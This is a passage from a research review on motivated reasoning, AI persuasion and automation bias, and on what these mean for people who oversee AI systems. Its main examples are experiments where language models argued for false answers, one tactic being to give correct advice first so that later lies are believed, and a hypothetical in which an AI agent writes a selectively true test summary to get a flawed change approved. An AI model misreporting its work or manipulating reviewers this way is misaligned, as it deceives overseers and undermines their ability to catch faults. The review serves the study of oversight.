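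Other teams have mostly had similar trouble. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias. For *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Democrats and Republicans read the tables equally well, whatever the results showed, and numeracy made no difference to that.

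Stagnaro and colleagues count six earlier failures to replicate, three mixed results (including Persson's) and one success by an independent team, which asked 504 Australians about climate change. Three years earlier, Connor and colleagues had drawn up a more favourable list, which credited two more American papers with reproducing the effect. Their own experiment shows how much the count depends on who is classifying the results. They planned to test 1,600 people on immigration policy but ran out of money after 746, recruited through a filter for British and Dutch participants. They say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no extra polarisation among the most numerate, while Stagnaro and colleagues class the paper as a failure to replicate.

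Counting papers is a crude way to settle this, since it gives a study of a few dozen students the same weight as one of a few thousand adults. Stagnaro and colleagues' study deserves the most weight because it combined a large random sample with the original numbers and a plan fixed in advance. It makes a general sophistication effect of the size Kahan reported look unlikely, at least in American politics. An effect limited to particular topics or countries is still possible.

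### Wanting something and expecting it

Even where numerate people do look more partisan, loyalty may not be the reason. People who dislike gun control usually also expect it not to work, which is a belief about the facts rather than a wish. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2021 that more able people may rely more on such prior beliefs. Since those beliefs tend to go with party, this would look like political bias in an experiment that sorts people by party.

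Relying on earlier beliefs can be sensible. Suppose someone has good grounds for being 90% sure that handgun bans reduce crime, then reads a study whose result is twice as likely if bans increase crime than if they reduce it. Her odds that bans reduce crime should fall from 9:1 to 9:2, which leaves her about 82% sure. Someone who started with the opposite belief would become more confident in it after reading the same study. Neither has done anything wrong, though to an observer they would seem to be drawing partisan conclusions from the same evidence.

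Strictly, people's expectations shouldn't affect their answers in Kahan's experiment, which asked what the study showed, not what was true. In practice, people recheck results that surprise them and accept others without rechecking, and those who can't make sense of a table may answer from general knowledge.

Maguire and colleagues saw this happen with a question in which neither party had a stake. Their table compared how often COVID-19 and flu patients had a dry cough. When it showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, as most people believed, 84% of participants read it correctly, but only 9% did when the headings were swapped.

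Kahan replies that loyalty to a group can shape both what people believe and how they treat new evidence. Their beliefs would then appear to determine how they treat the evidence, even though loyalty influenced both. This could be true, but an experiment that measures only beliefs and answers can't confirm it.

Two studies tested whether ability makes people rely more on their prior beliefs, and their results conflict. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people for their position on the issue before showing them the table. People were 6 points more accurate when the answer matched their prior beliefs, on top of an 8-point advantage when it suited their politics. Neither figure changed noticeably with numeracy, so the study doesn't support the idea that more able people rely more on either their beliefs or their politics.

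Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, did find a link between numeracy and biased reading of data. They recruited 1,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them before the test whether they expected a gun ban, or a skin cream, to make things better or worse. Numeracy didn't increase political bias, but numerate people were more accurate when the data table agreed with their expectations and less accurate when it didn't. This held for both guns and skin cream. That would be an important result, because few people have a group loyalty that affects how they judge a skin cream.

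This result may be unreliable because the analysis wasn't part of the original plan and overall accuracy was 49.9%, about what random guessing would produce. Also, on the skin cream question, people were right 61% of the time when the table contradicted their expectations and only 37% when it agreed with them, the reverse of the usual bias. Stagnaro's study had a larger, more representative sample and seems more reliable.

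An overseer may misread evidence because they expect a particular result, even if they don't want it. A reviewer who has watched an AI agent produce sound code for six months will expect the next change to be sound too, and may read an ambiguous test report as a sign that it is.

### Bending the evidence or stopping too soon

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) raise a different objection in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* They argue that even if Kahan's finding is real and he is right about how it comes about, it wouldn't be a case of motivated reasoning.

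For example, a supporter of gun control might see the table above, with 223 under "crime rose", and think at first glance that the ban failed. She doesn't want to believe that, so she works out the percentages, finds that the ban worked, and answers correctly. If the headings were swapped, the ban would appear at first glance to have worked, so she would stop there and get it wrong. Numerate and less numerate supporters have the same reason to do the sum in the first case and to skip it in the second. The numerate ones do better only in the first case, because they are better at sums.

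On this account, nobody distorts the evidence. When the numerate supporter calculates, she does so correctly, just as she would for a skin cream. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre describe this as "motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". They also point out a gap in the explanation. Numerate people often do the calculation for the skin cream, where nothing threatens them, so it isn't obvious why they should skip it in the gun version when they like what they see at first glance. Perhaps they skip it for fear of what they might find, which would be a way of avoiding evidence. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre add that in Kahan's data the effect seems to fade among extremely numerate people.

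The objection depends on Kahan's definition of motivated reasoning, which counts reasoning as motivated only if people give evidence more or less weight than it deserves because of what they want. A looser definition would also include people stopping their reasoning early because they like the answer, so the dispute would be partly about how to define the term.

The two processes, however, have opposite implications for oversight. Asking clever people to think harder gives them more opportunity to bend evidence if that is what they do, but it should help them more than others if their problem is stopping too soon. Ballarini and Sloman found some support for the second possibility. When they made people consider competing readings of the table before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to choose the correct reading when it contradicted their beliefs. The sample was too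 small to establish this or to refute Kahan, but the idea is easy to try.

Yu and Opfer changed the display instead, drawing each row of the table as a line of the same length, shaded to show the share of good and bad outcomes, so that readers could compare the shares by eye. This raised accuracy from 43% to 56%. It helped about as much with skin cream as with guns, so it seems to have made the problem easier without specifically reducing political bias. Even so, a reviewer who can see the right comparison at a glance is harder to mislead with a wrong one.

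### From party loyalty to a deadline

None of these experiments involved people reviewing an AI's work. A reviewer may want to approve a change because the deadline is tomorrow, she is proud of the project, or refusing would mean an awkward conversation with a colleague. Applying the experiments to oversight assumes that such motives affect reasoning the way political loyalty does, which is plausible but is an inference.

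Kahan and colleagues' own theory gives some reason to doubt it. They stress that very few factual questions become signs of group membership, and that on all the others, people who understand science better probably use that understanding to reach better conclusions. Whether a piece of software passes its tests is one of these ordinary questions. An engineer may also suffer for a mistake in a way that a citizen with a mistaken view of gun control never will. But she benefits from approving the software today, while a hidden fault may cause harm months later, and to someone else.

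An AI could exploit a reviewer's wishes without stating anything false. For example, an agent might test a program with and without its proposed change and get the same numbers as in Kahan's table. With the change, 223 runs pass and 75 fail. Without it, 107 pass and 21 fail. The agent's summary says that 223 runs passed with the change, compared with 107 without it. Both counts are correct, but the failure rate is 25% with the change and only 16% without it. A reviewer who hopes to ship the change will like the summary at first glance, and she will catch the problem only if she calculates the failure rates, which is well within her ability. An AI that has learned what its reviewers hope to hear could write every summary this way.

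If people's wishes at work bias their reasoning as political wishes do, the best available estimate of the advantage this gives an AI is about nine points, from Stagnaro and colleagues, who found much the same effect at every level of numeracy. A more able reviewer would still catch more faults than a less able one, including faults she would rather not find. But both would lose about the same amount of accuracy when they wanted the wrong answer to be true, so on this evidence greater ability would neither remove nor enlarge the AI's advantage. Choosing a reviewer who doesn't care whether the change ships might reduce that advantage more than choosing a cleverer one.

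The nine points come from a fixed table, and nobody argued for either reading of it. An AI that can answer a reviewer's doubts might therefore gain more than nine points.

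## Who resists an AI that is trying to persuade them?

In most experiments so far, nobody argued with the participants, and a trait that protects people from a misleading text may not protect them in a conversation. The best evidence on this comes from Jones and colleagues, who had AI advisers argue for right and wrong answers to reasoning questions. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but people who said they knew the subject were not. Finding out the correct answers afterwards made a much bigger difference than either of these.

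### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant first answered 30 questions, choosing between two answers and saying how sure they were. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic or general facts. The researchers had looked for questions that people find hard. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

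Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to defend in each conversation, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how many people switched to its answer.

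In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after every conversation with the AI (ground-truth feedback). On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, the AI persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure.

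Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who got no feedback, and the AI's record no longer made a difference. The AI persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the students in the three groups.

Experiment 3 was a harder test for the AI. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students got feedback. They also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for about half of them, to see how much the arguing added. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

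| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, AI always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, AI always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, AI always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, AI always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

An AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of the students who got no feedback, compared with 21% of those who did. Without feedback, the AI with a perfect record persuaded 38%, a difference from 48% that could easily be chance. Conversation was also much more persuasive than a hint (42% overall, compared with 17%).

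The first row of the table matters more for manipulation. When the AI had been right four times and then argued for a falsehood, it persuaded 67% of the students who had feedback and 38% of those who didn't. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback exposes an adviser that is always wrong, but it also strengthens trust in one that gives correct advice to build credibility before lying.

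### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, and that reliance fell only when they saw evidence of error. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the AI more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, which used the newer model GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the AI won 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant. After four correct answers it won 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

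That comparison was biased against finding that trust grows, because the AI was defending a true answer in 80% of those first conversations but in only about half of the final ones. An exploratory analysis used a fairer baseline, the first conversations of people whose adviser would be right half the time. Against that baseline, a helpful record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90% (p = .041). In a third analysis, which used all the first disagreements and adjusted for whether the AI was right, the rise was not statistically significant (p = .098). So a good record probably makes an AI somewhat more persuasive, but most of the trust was there before the AI had a record.

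People could also notice that an AI was unreliable and still follow it. In Experiment 1, students rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them took its side on the last question. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, the AI won 88% of disagreements when it was right and only 54% when it was wrong, so some students must have seen through the false arguments. They didn't hold this against the adviser later. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

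When feedback did convince students that the adviser was unreliable, they couldn't tell whether it was making honest errors or deceiving them. They rated the two explanations about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the AI had been told to mislead them. An overseer who makes the same mistake might report a manipulative system as a buggy one.

### AI persuaders and human ones

Experiment 4 also compared AI advisers with human ones. The human advisers were drawn from the experiment's 386 participants, who were American adults recruited online. AI advisers succeeded in 83% of all trials and human advisers in 65%, but these figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. On the final question, where every adviser disagreed with the participant, the success rates calculated from the paper's results were about 71% for the AI and 48% for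 the humans.

The humans were ordinary members of the public defending whatever answer the researchers gave them. In 48% of cases, they had rejected that answer themselves. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. So this is good evidence that an AI can out-argue an untrained stranger on a physics puzzle, but it doesn't show how a skilled human would have done. Jones and colleagues cite other 2026 experiments in which AI changed political opinions about as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters.

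Human advisers were bad at defending false answers. They won 65% of final disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the AI won 78% and 63%. They did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves. Being wrong lowered the human advisers' win rate more than the AI's, but that difference could be chance, so it is too early to say that people detect human bluffing better than AI bluffing. If they do, an overseer's sense of when a colleague is bluffing may work less well on an AI.

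### Who held out

The 671 students in the first three experiments filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Of its ten parts, need for cognition (enjoying effortful thought) had the clearest link with resistance. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.9 percentage points less persuasion. For comparison, feedback on an always-wrong adviser made a difference of 27 points in Experiment 3.

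The evidence for the link is fairly solid (p = .005), though it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .054) after a correction for testing ten parts of the questionnaire. The link remained significant after correction when the researchers measured how far people's confidence moved (corrected p = .009). They suggest that following the AI's fluent, fact-filled replies takes effort that people low in need for cognition may be unwilling to make.

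This does not show that people who enjoy thinking are harder to fool. The 3.9 points cover true and false arguments together, so these students may have been more discerning or just more stubborn. The comparison is also correlational, and the students answered the questionnaire after the conversations, so giving up several answers might have made some of them less fond of difficult thinking.

Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who claimed more expertise were more accurate on the initial questions, so the ratings reflected some real knowledge. But higher ratings didn't predict more resistance in any of the three subjects, or in all three combined (p = .40). In probability, people who claimed more expertise were if anything easier to persuade (p = .036). Only 3% of ratings were "advanced" and 19% were "none", so the experiments mostly compared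 people who knew little with people who knew a bit more, and can't show how a physicist would have fared.

Confidence protected people mainly when they were right. The researchers' model predicts that the AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% sure of, but only 60% if they were 90% sure. For people who started with a wrong answer, the same rise in confidence reduced the AI's success in persuading them of the correct one only from 83% to 77%. This is better than general stubbornness, which would have made people much less likely to accept correct advice.

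The confident people who were right presumably often had a reason for their answer that they could weigh against the AI's argument. Encouraging overseers to feel confident wouldn't give them such a reason. Of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

### When knowledge helps and when it doesn't

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether knowledgeable people resist a misleading AI. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, which was deliberately wrong about half the time, and people could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model that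 was already old when the paper appeared.

An AI's wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. After a deceptive explanation, belief in false headlines was 0.18 points higher for each standard deviation increase in people's self-rated knowledge of the topic (p = .02). Self-rated knowledge made no clear difference when people saw only a wrong verdict, or when the AI disputed a true headline. Because only one of several tests was positive, this is weak evidence that feeling knowledgeable can make people easier to deceive.

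People who score high on cognitive reflection tend to be better at telling true headlines from false ones when no AI is involved, but cognitive reflection gave no significant protection in this study. The researchers suggest that people may have deferred to the AI instead of reflecting. However, they measured cognitive reflection with only three trick problems per person, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

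Education looks more useful in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026). The 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. People without a degree trusted wrong answers only 0.19 points less than right ones. The gap was 0.56 points for people with a bachelor's degree, 0.59 for those with a master's, and 0.51 for those with a doctorate or professional degree.

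The paper credits graduate education in particular, but in these figures the difference is between people with a degree and people without one. That difference is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats each person's 40 ratings as if they came from 40 different people. Participants only reported their trust, so the study doesn't show whether they would have acted on the wrong answers.

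More experienced investors changed their minds less after talking to an AI in a study of investment advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. Among self-described advanced or expert investors, 38.6% changed their ranking, compared with 52.0% of beginners and intermediates. The more experienced group also moved less towards the AI's ranking, by an average of 0.96 compared with 1.40, on a scale where the largest possible gap between two rankings is 4.

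Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Experienced investors did feel less influenced (4.29 out of 7, against 5.14), a difference that remained significant. They also rated the AI as more morally trustworthy, so distrust doesn't explain their resistance.

| Study | Measure of knowledge | Task | What went with more of it |
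|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Self-rated expertise | Reasoning questions, in conversation | No clear difference in resistance |
| Danry and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge of the topic | News headlines with an AI explanation | More belief in false headlines |
| Fan and colleagues | Having a degree | Exam questions with an AI explanation | A bigger drop in trust for wrong answers |
| Rahman and colleagues | Self-rated investment experience | Ranking stocks, in conversation | Smaller changes of mind, on weak evidence |

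Part of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers measured knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge reflect both what they know and how highly they think of themselves, and a high opinion of themselves may make them careless. Having a degree is a more objective measure. It made little difference to discernment in the headline studies, but a degree is more likely to bring knowledge relevant to Fan's questions, which came from a test of academic and professional subjects.

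Resistance also seems to depend partly on whether people could check what the AI told them. Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), but more in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76). Readers can find a mistake in a calculation by working through it, but they can't spot an invented medical statistic just by reading it.

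Fan and colleagues also asked people what they had based each rating on. When people relied on the AI's explanation, their trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, their trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. But they used their own knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers. Knowledge seems to help people when they have the relevant knowledge and think to use it.

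In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 stuck to most of the false answers it had to defend, conceding in 8% of conversations overall. Almost half of all the times an AI conceded involved one puzzle, in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle by then, but GPT-4.5 had conceded 4.6% of the time when defending false answers to the questions they kept. Overseers probably can't count on a newer model to back down when they find the flaw in its argument.

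Headlines are hard to check from memory, and some knowledge of the topic may even make a false one more believable. In one false headline from Danry's study, Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign. Someone who follows abortion politics might find such a tour plausible but have no way of knowing whether it happened. People could, however, judge the reasoning. They believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support its verdict.

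The researchers in the stock-ranking study chose stocks that an investor could reasonably put in any order, so there was no correct ranking to verify. The experienced investors changed their rankings less, which shows that they were harder to persuade but not whether they were harder to fool.

This explanation was formed after the results were known, and the four studies differ in other ways, including whether they measured trust, belief or a choice. A proper test would give genuine experts and novices the same misleading arguments, only some of which they could check. If the explanation is right, expertise should help a software engineer much more when she can run the code an AI agent has written than when she has only the agent's account of a log she can't open.

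### Flattery, facts and personal details

Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with successful persuasion. They had a language model label each conversation for 14 features, such as appeals to authority or false statements, after checking its labels against those of human readers. Flattery, meaning compliments on the participant's intelligence or reasoning, had the strongest association with success. With the other features held constant, the odds of persuasion were 1.83 times as high when flattery was present, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Misleading statements had the next strongest association, with odds 1.58 times as high.

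An AI might also compliment people because they are already starting to agree with it. To reduce that problem, the researchers looked only at the AI's first message and adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was then the only tactic that predicted success, and the odds of success were 2.49 times as high when the AI used it. This makes it more likely that flattery itself persuades people, but only an experiment that assigns it at random could show whether it does.

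An AI may not need flattery to persuade people. In Fan's study, a flattering tone earned less trust than a neutral one in most subjects, and the most effective explanations combined a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations. Participants read one explanation at a time and never replied, so a compliment may have seemed less sincere than one that responded to something they had said. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. An overseer who watches for compliments may therefore not notice manipulation by an AI that sounds like a sober expert.

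The largest political experiments suggest that AI persuades people by giving them a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. These figures are averages over all participants, so they don't show which people resist.

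Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so a listener would have to check more than two claims a minute to catch the six or seven false ones. Following that much material takes ability and effort, so in McGuire's terms the ablest people may take in the most, but even they can't check it that quickly.

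Tailoring an argument to the listener has had very different effects across studies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 59% of investors changed their ranking when the case for a stock was framed around their circumstances and values, compared with 35% when it wasn't. Tailoring may have helped more there because a person's circumstances affect which investment suits them, so the tailored argument could seem more relevant without being misleading.

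Investors who got the tailored argument knew that it was influencing them more, but they didn't rate the AI as any less trustworthy or its advice as any less correct. There was also no sign that tailoring worked less well on experienced investors. Noticing an AI's influence may therefore be a poor defence against it. If personalisation works the same way on overseers, an AI that knows a reviewer is worried about speed could persuade her to accept a risky change by telling her it makes the program faster.

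### Suspicion without discernment

Telling people not to trust an AI makes it less persuasive. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each had a short conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party.

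On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop. The strongest warning also made people write more and argue more. Its effect didn't depend on how much people said they knew about the topic, but this doesn't show whether knowledgeable people were easier or harder to persuade.

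But ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful, and it was arguing for the economists' view. Without the warning, 34.4% of people dropped their mistaken belief completely, but only 22.1% did with it, so their extra arguing protected a mistaken belief. A similar warning might lead an overseer to reject more of a manipulative AI's false claims, but she would probably reject more of its true ones too, unless the warning also helped her tell them apart.

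## Does knowing the subject protect professionals from an AI's wrong advice?

Medicine offers the best evidence on this, because researchers can show real professionals wrong AI suggestions about cases with known answers. A working AI made some of the errors in these experiments and researchers planted the others, but nobody adapted the advice to deceive the people who received it. Most of the studies measure expertise by training or years in the job, not by self-ratings, which had no clear link with resistance in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Experienced professionals usually coped with wrong advice better than beginners, but few were unaffected by it, and some also rejected advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

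### Radiologists and a sham AI

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had made up. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

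| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. They were also less inclined than the inexperienced radiologists to follow a suggestion that exaggerated how suspicious a mammogram was.

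The AI may not have caused all of that drop. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so each row of the table compares different images, and the ones given wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The sham AI was also wrong on 30% of the 40 mammograms, and a more accurate AI can help radiologists a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a large Swedish screening trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The 2023 experiment shows how radiologists respond to an AI's errors, but not whether using an AI does more harm than good.

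### How much does experience help?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded people's judgments both with and without the AI, which helps separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the case. The largest comparison of beginners and veterans is *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed children's eardrums from 21 photographs as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind them. They then saw the same photographs with probabilities from a fictitious AI, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of them.

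The first two columns below show accuracy on those three photographs. The last two show resistance to incorrect advice and uptake of correct advice, both calculated from ratios in the paper.

| Clinical experience | Right without the AI | Right after wrong advice | Resistance | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 42% | 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 45% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 48% | 57% |
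| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 53% | 60% |

In a study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points when they were given wrong suggestions, the largest drop of any group. Hedman and colleagues nonetheless write that these doctors were not misled. They seem to base this on the ratio of right answers given up to right answers kept, which was 0.9 for this group. They treat any ratio below 1 as a good result, but 0.9 means that the doctors gave up right answers almost as often as they kept them.

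Experience did help, though. Each more experienced group resisted more of the wrong advice and accepted more of the good advice, so the most experienced doctors were not simply more stubborn. One likely reason is that more of their right answers rested on knowledge. Guessing among three diagnoses would be right 33% of the time, and the students barely beat that on the three photographs, so many of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to give up.

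Three photographs are a small sample, and people sometimes change their answers even without bad advice. When the AI agreed with a right answer, participants still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time, so some of the answers they gave up after wrong advice would probably have changed anyway.

A smaller study of X-rays had a similar result. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for injuries and disease in images of arms and hands. The AI was a real system that got only 12 of 21 cases right. When it was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, both groups improved by about the same amount (13.0 and 14.7 points). Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's diagnosis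 (33% of the time, against 19%). But each person judged only three cases, and the overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

The most complete protection appeared in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without an AI that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. In half the scans, the AI had flagged something harmless, such as a normal loop in a blood vessel. The three beginners said that an aneurysm was certainly not present at 63% of the falsely flagged places when they read without the AI, but at only 23% when they read with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for three very experienced ones.

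With three people in each group, one unusually confident specialist could account for much of that result. The beginners also had the most to gain from the AI, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. And two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them. An overseer could likewise judge an AI's claim to be false and still act on it, because she would find it hard to defend overruling the system if she turned out to be wrong.

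*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the sharpest contrast between trainees and trained professionals, but it had the least data. In the study, 21 clinicians reviewed children's records, some of which came with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees never reached the right decision, while clinicians who had finished their training did so 67% of the time. Only about ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, so these percentages are very weak evidence. When the AI was right, the trained clinicians were right just 56% of the time, compared with 69% for trainees, which hints that their independence also led them to reject more correct suggestions.

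These studies mostly compare professionals with people still learning the job. Overseers are more likely to differ from each other as senior pathologists do, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on differences of that kind. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate in front of them. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum percentage needed for one kind of DNA test.

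In 38 of the 560 readings with the AI, or 7%, a pathologist who had been right went along with a wrong estimate from the AI. In 29, the AI's estimate helped a pathologist correct a mistake. The 7% is a share of all the readings, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so it doesn't measure how often pathologists resisted wrong advice. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

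More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. A ten-second time limit made everyone rely on it more. The limit also made wrong reversals worse, though not more common. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit. An overseer with a long queue may face similar time pressure.

### When a wrong answer comes with evidence

In most of these experiments, the AI supplied little beyond a verdict or a mark on an image. Language models can also give explanations and sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors use them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI assistant's answer and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and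 a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. They never found out which answers were correct.

The assistant raised accuracy across the 736 decisions from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. But when they disagreed with the assistant, what they did depended heavily on whether they thought its sources supported its advice.

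| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: took the correct advice | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer almost always kept their own. Physicians gave up a right answer 17 times when the AI was wrong, and in 15 of those cases they had first judged that a passage supported the AI's answer.

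These physicians had to check the evidence, unlike people whose automation bias leads them to follow a machine without checking. They were usually willing to change their minds when the evidence seemed good, but a passage can look like good evidence for a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages dealt with the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. The researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the physicians weren't simply deferring to a famous source.

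It was also reasonable to trust the assistant more when the passages seemed to support its answer. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 of the questions. When most of them saw support, the assistant was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But if experts respond to evidence, someone who can fake the evidence can exploit that.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the physician was initially right and the assistant wrong in only 48 decisions. When sources appeared to support the wrong answer, physicians could plausibly have resisted it anywhere from 17% to 53% of the time. More importantly, the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random. Physicians may have read the sources more generously because they were already starting to prefer the assistant's answer. The questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may also have been harder. Randomly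 attaching supporting, irrelevant or no passages to right and wrong answers would show how much the citations matter.

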